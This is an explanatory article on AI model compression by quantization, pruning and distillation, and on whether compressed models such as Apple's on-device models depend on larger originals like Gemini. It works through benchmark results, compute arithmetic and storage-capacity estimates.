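# Model compression and dependence on the original large model

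## What does it mean for a compressed model to depend on the original?

Model compression means making a smaller or cheaper AI model from a larger trained one. Developers do it because large models are expensive to run, need several specialised chips, can take seconds to answer, and do not fit on a phone. A compressed model runs on less hardware but is usually less capable.

Whether a compressed model is independent of the original depends on what "independent" means. It may run for years on a device with no connection to the original, but someone had to pay to train the original before it could be compressed. When the compressed model goes out of date, its owner may also need a large model, perhaps a newer one, to make the next version.

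### Parameters, tokens, compute and cross-entropy

Most of the models at issue are large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A language model is a very long calculation with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers. AFM 3 Core, the smaller of the two language models that run on Apple's devices, has 3 billion parameters, according to Apple's introduction to the third generation of its foundation models. The largest models have hundreds of billions or more.

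Text goes in and comes out as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP. For the usual design there is a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

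Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter per token to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. By this rule, training a 3-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Training a model a hundred times larger on ten times as much text takes a thousand times as much compute.

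Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of −ln p over all the tokens in a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model would score 1.39 if it always gave the right token a probability of one quarter, 0.69 if it always gave it one half, and 0 if it predicted perfectly. Training adjusts the weights to lower this number. Researchers also use it to compare models of different sizes, although a single average over all kinds of text doesn't show whether a model has become worse at a particular skill, such as arithmetic.

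### Three routes to a smaller model

Quantization keeps every parameter but stores each one with fewer bits. A model with 4 billion parameters takes up 8 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 2 gigabytes at 4 bits. That difference determines whether the model fits on a phone. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that flagship phones by 2026 supported models of up to roughly 4 billion parameters at 4 bits. Developers can round the weights after training, or imitate the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it, as Apple did with its AFM 3 models. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, puts the extreme lower bound at 2 bits in its explainer *Techniques to Make Large Language Models Smaller*.

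Pruning removes parameters from a model, either as single weights or as whole neurons or layers. The developer estimates how much each part contributes to the output, deletes the parts that contribute least, and often trains the remaining model a little further to recover lost performance.

Distillation trains a new, smaller model (the student) to imitate the large one (the teacher), which stays unchanged. The student has its own weights and may have a different design. It can learn from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, or only from text the teacher has written. Getting the probabilities requires access to the teacher's internals, as Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper* explains, but anyone who can put questions to a model can collect its answers. MacRumors' *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini* (2026),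 relaying a report by The Information, describes an example of training on text, in which Apple gives tasks to Gemini, Google's large model, and trains smaller models on its answers and the reasoning behind them.

Writers disagree about whether distillation counts as compression. Some use the word only for quantization and pruning, which alter an existing model, and treat distillation separately because it trains a new one. CSET lists distillation separately for clarity but says in a footnote that it is a compression technique. The British government's guidance *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, also calls it a compression technique. Here, "compression" covers all three.

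The wider sense also has historical support. In *Model compression*, Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) started with ensembles of hundreds or thousands of classifiers, too large for a hearing aid or a handheld organiser, and trained a single small model to reproduce their output. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) generalised the method and called it distillation.

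### Run time, creation, renewal

A small model depends on a larger one at run time if it needs the larger model to answer queries. It depends on the larger model for creation if nobody could have made it without that model, and for renewal if its owner needs a large model to keep it up to date.

MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Apple executive Amar Subramanya described four of the company's new models, including the on-device ones, as "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models". One of the on-device models, AFM 3 Core, answers requests on the phone's own chip, so it does not depend on Gemini at run time and would answer exactly as before if Google switched Gemini off.

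Dependence for creation is harder to define, because it has a trivial sense and a serious one. In the trivial sense, distillation requires a teacher and quantization requires trained weights. In the serious sense, nobody could have made an equally good small model without the original. A quantized model clearly derives from the original, since its weights are the original's in rounded form, but someone might still have trained a different model that performs as well in the same memory. A distilled student has its own weights, and ordinary training on ordinary data might have produced equally good ones. The only way to tell whether a compressed model depends on the original in the serious sense is to compare it with a directly trained model of the same size.

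The public record on Apple's models does not contain that comparison. Apple's account of the training lists public, licensed and synthetic data, a foundation common to all the models, and several stages of later training. It mentions collaboration with Google but not distillation. AppleInsider, an outlet sympathetic to Apple, interprets Gemini's role as a final polish. The word "refined" is consistent with that interpretation, but also with a much larger role. Human graders preferred the new AFM 3 Core on 45.6 percent of prompts and its 2025 predecessor on 23.3 percent, but Apple had also made many other changes between the two models, including to the scale of the initial training.

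*Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta developed for personal devices. The larger Muse Spark served as its teacher in the later part of training. Meta found this better than reinforcement learning alone, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. This is some evidence that the teacher helped at that size and stage of training, but it comes from the developer and does not show what Meta could have achieved by putting the resources spent on the teacher into the small model instead.

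Developers sometimes distil a model so that it will work with components already adapted to the original. Apple's dictation feature uses an audio encoder, a network that converts sound into the representations that the language model takes as input. *Compressing Streaming Neural Audio Encoders via Latent-Space Distillation* (2026) gives two reasons for distilling a small encoder from a larger one instead of training it independently. The larger encoder's representation of sound was already good, and a language model trained jointly with that encoder had adapted to the geometry of the representation. An independently trained encoder might recognise speech just as well but be incompatible with that language model.

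Nobody has a full count of how many models were trained using a teacher model. *Model Maps* (2026), a framework for tracing which models were used to make others, separates dependencies in training from dependencies in deployment, which is close to the distinction between needing the original to create a compressed model and needing it to run one. It lists as distilled the 1-, 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3 and an Apple on-device model whose teacher Apple did not identify. It counts a model as distilled only if the developer uses the term, but finds that many developers train on another model's text without calling this distillation, so the true number must be larger than the list suggests.

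How an owner renews a student model depends on what has become outdated. *AI Insights* warns that the owner has to update the student as policies or datasets change. Fresh data may be enough for that, with or without the old teacher. If rivals have moved to stronger models, new facts will not help much, and the owner needs a better teacher or a large training run of its own. Apple has secured a better teacher by contract. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration under which the next generation of Apple's models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" (Google, 2026). Meta owns its teacher. A company that trains on a rival's outputs without permission has no assured access to its teacher, and in 2026 laboratories were fighting over this practice.

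*AI Insights* is correct that distillation gives "independence from external LLM providers" at run time, which matters in an outage. But the guidance also has the developer collect the teacher's answers to 2,000 to 5,000 prompts, test the student, and go back to the teacher for more examples wherever the student fails, over two or three rounds. An organisation that followed this procedure would still depend on the provider every time it built a new version.

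### Systems that still call the large model

Some products pair a small model with a large one. In the simplest arrangement, called routing, software sends easy queries to the small model and hard ones to the large one. Apple's assistant works this way. AppleInsider describes AFM Cloud, which runs on Apple's servers, as the model for requests too demanding for the device. Apple reserves a still larger model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, for complex reasoning and for tasks in which the model operates other software. The assistant as a whole therefore depends on larger models at run time, although the model on the phone can run without them. Without a connection, the assistant can answer only the queries that the small model can handle.

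The large model that such a product calls need not be the one that taught the small model. Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, said that Apple uses "none of the models that Google deploys to its customers" (Bloomberg Government, *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy*, 2026). By his account, Apple needed Google's Gemini to create its assistant, but the assistant relies on Apple's own larger models at run time, although his wording doesn't rule out that one of those is a customised model related to Gemini. The assistant also needs Google's data centres for the hardest requests, because AFM 3 Cloud Pro runs on Nvidia chips in Google Cloud.

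Speculative decoding creates a closer dependence, because the large model must run throughout generation. A small model drafts the next few tokens, say five, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, which takes little longer than producing one token. If the small model assigned a drafted token probability q and the large model assigns it p, the system keeps the token with probability min(1, p/q). A token is therefore always kept if p is at least q, and kept half the time if q is 0.6 and p is 0.3. At the first rejection, the system discards the rest of the draft, draws a replacement token with probabilities proportional to max(0, p − q), and starts a new draft. The finished text follows exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone, so the small model speeds up generation without adding any ability.

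Run-time dependence does not always require a network connection or another company. *Muse Glimmer 30B* lists support for speculative decoding among the tools that on-device models rely on, and in that setting both models in the pair can run on one computer. Apple's larger on-device model, AFM 3 Core Advanced, has 20 billion parameters. The phone stores them all in flash memory and loads a selection into working memory for each request, so only 1 to 4 billion are active at a time. Apple calls the underlying technique Instruction-Following Pruning, but the phone keeps the pruned parameters because the next request may need them. The active network therefore depends on the full model for every answer.

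### The short term

Much of the argument about distillation concerns what it can do in the short term, meaning the period in which the teacher is still better than anything the student's owner could train alone. This period has no fixed length. For a hospital with one server, it might never end. For a company with plenty of chips, it might end within a year or two, and sooner if the company loses access to new teachers, because its last teacher would stay the same while its own methods improved. Apple said in the January announcement that Google's technology offered "the most capable foundation" for its models, which suggests that Apple was still in this period, though a joint press statement about a signed deal is weak evidence. The definition hardly applies where one company owns both models, as with Muse Spark and Muse Glimmer, because the owner has already trained the teacher.

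In the short term, an owner gains from distilling almost by definition, provided that enough of the teacher's ability reaches the student. One question is therefore how much ability survives. *AI Insights* says 80 to 95 percent on the task in question, but gives no source for the figure. The other question is whether somebody could have skipped the large training run and trained an equally good small model directly.

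In the first experiment that Hinton and colleagues reported, a large network made 67 errors on the test images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained directly, but 74 when also trained to match the large network's probabilities. Training it this way therefore preserved nearly all of the large network's accuracy. It is less clear whether the smaller network needed the large one to reach that accuracy. The large network had been trained with several techniques that improve performance on new images, including shifting the training images by up to two pixels, and the directly trained small network had none of them. With the same techniques, it might have closed part of the gap.

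In a further test, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test set, after they corrected one number, its bias against answering "3", which they tuned on the test set itself. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to images of other digits, such as a 2 that looks a little like a 3. The teacher, however, had learned about 3s from labelled pictures, and anyone who had those pictures could have trained the student on them directly.

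## How far can a trained model be shrunk before it loses ability?

Quantization rounds the trained model's own weights, and pruning removes some of them. Current reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, keep nearly all of their benchmark performance at 8 bits per weight and usually most of it at 4. Below 4 bits, the loss depends on the model's size, the task's difficulty and how much repair work is done afterwards. This repair work usually needs the original model as a teacher.

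### Rounding a weight

Most developers release their models at 16 bits per weight, which allows 65,536 different values. Four bits allow 16. Quantization software therefore splits the weights into small groups, commonly of 128, and gives each group its own grid of evenly spaced levels. The distance between two levels is the scale, s. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, define it as

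s = (max − min) / (2^b − 1)

where max and min are the largest and smallest numbers in the group and b is the number of bits.

Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.30 to 0.45 and b is 4. There are 15 steps between the 16 levels, so s is 0.05. To store the weight 0.12, the software divides it by 0.05, which gives 2.4, and adds an offset of 6 so that the lowest weight in the group lands on level 0. It rounds the result, 8.4, and stores 8. When the model runs, the software subtracts the 6 and multiplies by 0.05, which restores the weight as 0.10, an error of 0.02. At 2 bits there are only three steps, each 0.25 wide, and the same weight comes back as 0.

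Storing a 16-bit scale for every 128 weights adds an eighth of a bit per weight. Developers also tend to leave the most sensitive parts of a model at higher precision, so a file's label can understate its size. In *ThinkBit*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) found that the popular publisher Unsloth's "2-bit" files for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, use between 2.82 and 3.62 bits per parameter.

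Outliers cause much of the error, because the largest and smallest numbers in a group set the scale for all the others. If one weight in the example were 3.0, the scale would grow to 0.22. All the weights between −0.30 and 0.45 would then share four levels, and 0.12 would be rounded to 0.22.

The same thing happens when developers quantize the numbers a model computes as it runs, which they often do. Liu and colleagues tested this on the cache, a model's stored record of the text so far. They used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that has very large constants, called biases, in the layers that produce the cache. Quantizing the cache to 4 bits with one method cut the model's average score on five benchmarks from 63.3 to 6.3. Another 4-bit method, which rounds the numbers before the model adds the biases, kept the average at 61.6.

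Several standard methods reduce this error. AWQ runs sample text through the model to find the most important channels, then rescales them so that rounding distorts them less. GPTQ rounds one column of weights at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to offset the error so far. Other methods rotate the numbers, which spreads each outlier over many positions, and undo the rotation later.

### Rounding after training or during it

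Developers call all of this post-training quantization when they apply it once to a finished model, using a small sample of text to set the scales. It takes little compute and no further training.

Quantization-aware training rounds the weights during training. The software keeps a high-precision copy of every weight but makes its predictions with the rounded versions, so the training error includes the effect of rounding. Working out how to adjust the weights is difficult because a tiny change to a weight usually leaves its rounded value unchanged. The software therefore usually calculates the correction as though there were no rounding and applies it to the high-precision copy. After many small corrections, some of the copies cross the boundary between two rounding levels, and their rounded values change. In one long run on Qwen3-1.7B, Sukthanker and Cameron found that 6.4 percent of the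 stored whole numbers had changed, each by one level.

The training signal can come from ordinary text or from the original model. Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*, compared the two on 4-bit versions of NVIDIA's own models. When the original served as teacher, they trained the 4-bit version to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

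Σ p(y) × ln( p(y) / q(y) )

where p(y) is the probability the original gives to token y, q(y) is the probability the 4-bit version gives it, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero when the two agree exactly. On a 49-billion-parameter model, training on text brought the cross-entropy back to the original's 0.408, which looks like a full recovery, but left a divergence of 0.311. Training against the original left a divergence of 0.004, with a slightly worse cross-entropy of 0.416. So the model trained on text predicted the text as well as the original did while behaving quite differently from it.

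This matters most for models that learned their skills through reinforcement learning. AceReason Nemotron, a 7-billion-parameter model for maths and code, scored 63.5 at 16 bits on AIME 2025, an American school maths competition. Simple 4-bit rounding reduced the score to 58.7. Further training on text reduced it to 46.1, because the text came from an earlier training stage and undid some of what reinforcement learning had added. Training the model to match the original raised the score to 62.0, even when Xin and colleagues used only code and no maths as training text. The runs used between 0.3 billion and 6 billion tokens, far fewer than a full training run uses. The scores are slightly inflated because the researchers picked the best of ten checkpoints from each run using the same benchmarks they reported.

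### Measurements from 8 bits down to 2

*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) reports results for five open reasoning models on the same tests at several precisions. Four of the models are distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. The fifth, QwQ, was trained with reinforcement learning. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across three maths benchmarks, one programming benchmark and one graduate-level science benchmark. In the 8-bit column, the activations (the numbers computed while the model runs) and the cache are at 8 bits, as well as the weights.

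| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4-bit weights, AWQ | 3-bit weights, AWQ | 3-bit weights, GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 48.5 | 49.1 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 37.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 63.5 | 61.7 | 62.2 | 57.3 | 56.0 |
| Llama 8B | 61.3 | 60.4 | 58.1 | 46.8 | 49.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 70.7 | 71.9 | 70.4 | 66.7 | 65.5 |
| QwQ 32B | 79.0 | not tested | 78.1 | 72.9 | 72.6 |

At 8 bits, the changes in score go in both directions and are mostly noise. At 4 bits, the models lose between 0.3 and 3.2 points. Losses grow sharply between 4 and 3 bits, where the smallest model loses about 11 or 20 points, depending on the method, and the larger Qwen models and QwQ lose 4 to 8. Liu and colleagues found much the same a year earlier on an overlapping set of models. They called 4-bit weights nearly lossless and 3-bit weights risky.

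Quantizing a model to 4 bits is nearly lossless on average, but there are exceptions. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models Under Compute* (2025) reports that 4-bit GPTQ significantly lowered the scores of a model called L1 on law-school admission questions, AIME and graduate science. Its researchers used only 8-bit versions after that. The quantization method also matters. *CodeQuant2* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B scored 61.3 percent on AIME 2025 with its method and 52.1 percent with the method's predecessor, both using 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations.

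Quantization lowers scores more on harder tasks. Lotfi and colleagues found that 3-bit AWQ barely changed QwQ's score on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems (95.7 before and 95.9 after), but cut its score on AIME problems from 76.7 to 60.0. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) also finds larger losses on harder maths and in smaller models. A developer who tests a quantized model only on easy questions will therefore underestimate how much ability it has lost.

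Very large models can be compressed further with less loss. *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and takes about 670 GB at its native 8 bits. A version averaging 4.82 bits (377 GB) lost 0.68 percent of its average score over nine benchmarks, and a version averaging 2.70 bits (212 GB) lost 0.94 percent. The 2.70-bit version gives more bits to the layers that need them. With a more uniform 2-bit format, the sister model DeepSeek-V3 lost 8.9 percent, and a later release of V3 lost 14.7 percent, with its AIME 2024 score falling from 57.9 to 31.3. The two formats were tested on different models, so some of the gap may come from the models.

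Plain rounding to 2 bits badly damages mid-sized models. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues, 2026) applied 2-bit GPTQ to two Qwen3 models. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen3-8B fell from 92.4 to 17.2 and Qwen3-32B from 93.0 to 65.0. Qwen3-32B lost only 2.5 points on GSM8K but fell from 70.0 to 16.7 on AIME 2026.

Repairing a model after compression greatly affects how far it can be shrunk before it loses ability. Sukthanker and Cameron set each layer's precision according to its sensitivity, search for the best whole numbers, and then retrain the compressed model with the original as teacher.

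| Model | Size before and after (GB) | MATH-500 before and after | AIME before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.44 → 0.52 | 91.2 → 73.0 | 41.4 → 12.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.4 → 2.08 | 96.9 → 92.2 | 71.2 → 46.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.5 → 3.74 | 97.5 → 94.8 | 73.6 → 57.7 |

Qwen3-8B scores 92.2 on MATH-500 after repair and 17.2 with plain rounding. The two groups scored answers slightly differently, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap. In a separate test on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, adjusting only the scales and a few other high-precision numbers, under 1 percent of the model, raised the MATH-500 score from 14.8 to 47.5 without changing any stored whole number. Most of the remaining gain came from longer training on complete worked solutions. Some of those solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, so the repaired model is not purely a compressed version of the original.

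Even after repair, AIME scores fall by 16 to 29 points. It is hard to see what a model has lost from a MATH-500 score near 95, so I would give AIME more weight when judging whether a 2-bit model is as able as its original.

### Failing to finish

Some of the lost accuracy is easy to recover, which suggests that rounding doesn't always destroy the underlying ability. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model at 3 bits, Lotfi and colleagues counted 265 wrong answers on MATH-500. In 139 of them, the model had reached the correct answer in its working but failed to settle on it. Rounding had also lengthened its average working from about 5,200 tokens to 23,400. Rounding disturbs the model's probabilities most where the next token was already uncertain, and at those points a word like "wait" can start a new line of thought. When the researchers made 50 such words less likely, the 3-bit model's accuracy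 improved by up to 14.2 percent. They chose the strength of the penalty by its results on the test benchmarks, so the gain will probably be somewhat smaller on other tasks.

Alimaskina and colleagues saw the same failure at 2 bits and built software that detects repeated stretches of text. If the model has already given an answer, the software stops it and returns that answer. Otherwise, it reruns the question on the 16-bit original. This raises Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 from 17.2 to 74.2, but the compressed model again depends on having the original available at run time. The looping also cancels the time saved by compression. On the group of tasks where the 2-bit models often failed to finish, they took more than four times as long as the originals when answering one question at a time.

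### A better-trained model is harder to round

Kumar and colleagues offered an explanation for part of the size pattern in *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024). They trained models of several sizes on varying amounts of text, rounded each one afterwards, and measured how much the cross-entropy rose. Their fit has the form

δ = C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/c)

where δ is the rise in cross-entropy, D the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters, P the bits per weight after rounding, and C, a, b and c are positive constants that they fitted to the results. The damage grows with training data, shrinks with model size and rises exponentially as the bits run out. Their intuition is that a model packs more information into its weights as it trains on more text, so the same disturbance does more harm.

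Extra training data can therefore eventually make the rounded model worse, because the damage from rounding grows by more than the original model improves. Developers commonly train the small models in a family on about as much text as the large ones, which gives the small ones many more tokens per parameter. On this account, rounding harms small models so much partly because training has made such full use of their weights.

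Later work applies much the same principle to other settings. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) covers models trained with rounding applied during training and treats fewer bits as fewer effective parameters. It replaces the parameter count N with N × f(P), where f rises towards 1 as the precision P increases and then levels off. If f were 0.8 at some precision, a 10-billion-parameter model would behave like an 8-billion-parameter one at full precision. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) derives a related result mathematically for a much simpler kind of model, in which one common kind of rounding during training acts like a loss of training data plus an extra error term. Neither result removes the trade-off that Kumar and colleagues found for rounding after training, though the repaired 2-bit models show that training again can recover much of the lost ability.

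These results suggest comparing models at equal memory rather than equal parameter count. Liu and colleagues found that 32-billion-parameter models at 3 bits beat a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits by about 17 points on a programming benchmark, at roughly the same 14.5 GB. Sukthanker and Cameron report that Qwen3-14B at 2 bits scores 57.7 on AIME in 3.74 GB, while Qwen3-1.7B at 16 bits scores 41.4 in 3.44 GB. The advantage disappears at about half a gigabyte, where a developer may do about as well with a smaller model as with a more heavily compressed larger one. Qwen3-1.7B at 2 bits scores 73.0 on MATH-500 in 0.52 GB, and Qwen3-0.6B at 8 bits scores 76.0 in 0.64 GB.

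### Pruning, and why the original comes back as teacher

Developers commonly decide which parts of a model to prune by running sample text through it and recording how strongly each neuron or layer affects the output. They can then make the layers narrower (width pruning) or remove whole layers (depth pruning). The pruned model usually performs badly until they retrain it, because pruning changes the inputs that each remaining layer was trained to handle.

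NVIDIA's Minitron models are the best-known case. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), the company's researchers cut Nemotron-4, a 15-billion-parameter model, down to Minitron 8B and retrained it on one fortieth of the tokens used for NVIDIA's earlier Nemotron-3 8B. They recommend width pruning for models of up to 15 billion parameters, and retraining only on the original's probabilities, without ordinary next-token training. For models that have lost many layers, they recommend also matching some of the original's internal states.

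Retraining saves less compute than it saves tokens, because the teacher has to run too. Training an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 48 billion operations per token by the 6 × N × D rule. Running the 15-billion-parameter teacher adds about 30 billion, for a total of 78 billion. Retraining on a fortieth of the tokens therefore takes about a twenty-fifth of the compute of direct training.

That figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose a company wants models of 15, 8 and 4 billion parameters. Training each one directly on the same amount of text would take compute proportional to 15 + 8 + 4 = 27. Training only the largest and deriving the other two at Minitron's rate would take about 15.6, a little over 40 percent less. But if the company wanted only the 8-billion-parameter model, pruning would take about 15.3 instead of 8, nearly twice as much. Pruning saves compute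 for a company that already has the large model or wants it anyway. The comparison with Nemotron-3 also somewhat favors pruning, because Nemotron-3 belonged to an older generation.

NVIDIA then applied the method to other models. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) describes two 4-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, one pruned in width and the other in depth. The width-pruned version was more accurate. The paper also proposes a model family in which only the largest model gets a full training run.

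*Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) describes pruning a Polish-language model and retraining the remaining weights on the original model's probabilities alone. According to the paper, the Minitron method needs less than 3 percent of the original training data and produces models that score up to 16 percent better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, than models of the same size trained from scratch. The 16 percent gain is the best case, so it is encouraging evidence for pruning but not a typical result.

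The original model is useful as a teacher after pruning for several reasons. At each position in a text, it gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, while ordinary text gives only one correct token. The pruned model also starts as a damaged copy of the original, so it needs to recover the original's behaviour. And many developers who compress an open model don't have its training data, or couldn't repeat its reinforcement learning if they did. The AceReason result shows what can happen without a teacher, at least for quantization. In practice, developers need the original both to supply the heavily compressed model's starting weights and to train it to recover lost ability.

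### How much can the weights hold?

A model can still work when compressed below 2 bits per parameter, the lower bound in the CSET explainer by Miller and Lohn, whose sources end in 2023. Sukthanker and Cameron list a version of Qwen3-8B called 1-bit Bonsai, which takes 1.16 GB, or 1.13 bits per parameter. It scores 71.8 on MATH-500, well below the original's 96.9.

The number of facts a model can store is limited, because a file can't hold more information than it has bits. It is hard to measure how close a model comes to that limit using ordinary text, because facts repeat and a reader can often guess one from another. Allen-Zhu and Li avoided this problem in *Physics of Language Models* (2024) by training models on artificial facts whose information content they controlled. For example, a million invented people might each have a birthplace chosen at random from 256 cities. Each birthplace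 contains exactly 8 bits of information, because log2 256 = 8, and nothing else in the data reveals it. A model that recalls them all has stored 8 million bits about birthplaces. Dividing the total number of bits stored by the number of parameters gives the model's capacity in bits per parameter.

Allen-Zhu and Li found that language models can store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even when quantized to 8 bits. A 7-billion-parameter model could therefore hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. This is a ceiling under favourable conditions, and real text mentions many facts only a few times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a much less optimistic estimate by Lu and colleagues, that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100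 passes through the data.

Later measurements disagree about how many bits a model can store per parameter. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style models on random sequences, which contain no pattern to learn, so the models could predict them only by memorising them. They found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) follows their approach with random labels and a different family of small models, and finds about 0.78. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures adapters, small sets of extra weights that a developer trains on top of a finished model, and finds at least 2.00 bits per adapter parameter on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The number evidently depends on the architecture, the data and the length of training. These works agree better on the order of magnitude, and the studies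 that compared several sizes found that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

### A 70-billion-parameter model and a small student

A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB of storage at 16 bits per parameter and 35 GB at 4 bits. If it can store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, it could hold 140 gigabits (17.5 GB) of facts, while a student model with 1 billion parameters could hold 2 gigabits. With Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, the figures would be 252 and 3.6 gigabits, and with the lowest estimate they would be about 55 and 0.8 gigabits. The larger model could hold 70 times as much in each case.

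If the large model held as many facts as it could, the student could keep at most about 1.4 percent of them, however well it was taught. A model of the student's size trained directly would have the same limit. A teacher might affect which facts the student learns, or how quickly it learns them, but can't increase the number it can hold.

Quantization preserves facts better because it keeps all the parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits of knowledge per parameter is known to hold for quantized models down to 8-bit precision. At 8 bits, the 70-billion-parameter model takes 70 GB and could still hold 140 gigabits of knowledge. A 16-bit model in the same 70 GB would have 35 billion parameters and could hold half as much. At 2 bits per parameter, the file is 17.5 GB, the same size as the knowledge it might contain, so a full model would lose facts unless every stored bit carried some.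 Below 2 bits, a full model must lose facts. Real models may not be full, which would help explain why 1-bit Bonsai still scores 57.8 on MMLU, compared with 73.0 for the original and 25 for guessing.

We cannot work out from this arithmetic how small a model can be and still reason well, because the capacity experiments use data from which patterns have been deliberately removed. Storing a thousand random telephone numbers takes a thousand entries, because no entry helps with any other. But a person who knows the sums of single digits and a rule for carrying can add numbers of any length. Skills of this kind may take up little room compared with the cases they cover.

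Benchmark results also show that compression can damage skills as well as factual knowledge. When Sukthanker and Cameron compressed Qwen3-8B to 2 bits, it lost 8 points on MMLU, which depends heavily on knowledge, and fewer than 5 on MATH-500, as one would expect if compression removed facts first. But it also lost 24 points on AIME, which depends much more on long reasoning than on recall.

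## How closely can a student model match its teacher?

Given enough training text, a distilled student can come close to a teacher that is only a little better than itself. The gap grows as the teacher improves, and beyond some point a better teacher produces a worse student. Experiments on web text show this pattern fairly clearly, but only some experiments on reasoning do. In reasoning, a teacher's test score is sometimes a poor guide to what a student will learn from it.

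### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

A language model first computes a raw score, z, for every token in its vocabulary and then converts the scores into probabilities:

p(a) = exp(z_a / τ) / Σ exp(z_b / τ)

Here p(a) is the probability of token a, and the sum runs over every token b in the vocabulary. The temperature, τ, is 1 in ordinary use. In soft-label distillation, teacher and student read the same text, and training lowers the loss

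L = −τ² × Σ p(a) × ln q(a)

where p(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, q(a) is the student's, and both use the same temperature. The factor τ² keeps the size of the corrections roughly constant when the developer changes the temperature.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens and the training text reads "She poured the tea into a cup". The teacher and two possible students give these probabilities for the last word:

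| Token | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| mug | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| piano | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.28 |

Ordinary training uses only the fact that the next word was "cup". Both students gave that word a probability of 0.70, so both have a loss of −ln 0.70, or 0.36, and training corrects them equally. The soft-label loss at a temperature of 1 is 0.68 for student A and 1.37 for student B. Student A's loss is the lowest possible because its probabilities match the teacher's exactly. Student B's is higher because it treats "piano" as the most likely alternative to "cup". With ordinary text, student B would need many more examples about cups of tea to correct this error.

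Raising the temperature flattens the teacher's probabilities. At a temperature of 2, they become 0.56, 0.35 and 0.09, so the unlikely tokens count for more. Many developers have used high temperatures for this reason. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) tried temperatures from 0.5 to 10 in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a study mostly by Apple researchers, and got the best students at 1. They suggest that earlier work favoured higher temperatures because it reused training data, which they avoided. In ordinary language many continuations are reasonable, and a student needs to learn how reasonable each one is.

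For this method, a developer needs the teacher's weights or an interface that reveals its probabilities. The two models also need the same vocabulary, or a way to match one vocabulary to the other. The teacher has to process each training text once, and the developer can save the resulting probabilities. Busbridge and colleagues calculate that saving all of them for a vocabulary of 32,168 tokens takes 129 kilobytes per token of text, or about 260 petabytes for 2 trillion tokens. Saving only the 128 largest probabilities at each position raised the student's cross-entropy by 0.11. Combining these with ordinary next-token training, at a weight of 30 percent, reduced the difference to within 0.01. The saved file would then take roughly 1.5 petabytes, and the developer could use it to train any number of students without running the teacher again.

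### Learning from its text, or from its corrections

In output distillation, the teacher writes answers and the student trains on them as on any other text. For reasoning tasks, developers also collect the teacher's written steps, and usually discard attempts that end in a wrong answer. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) gives two reasons why output distillation is the usual method for reasoning: closed models often don't reveal their probabilities, and models from different families divide text into different tokens.

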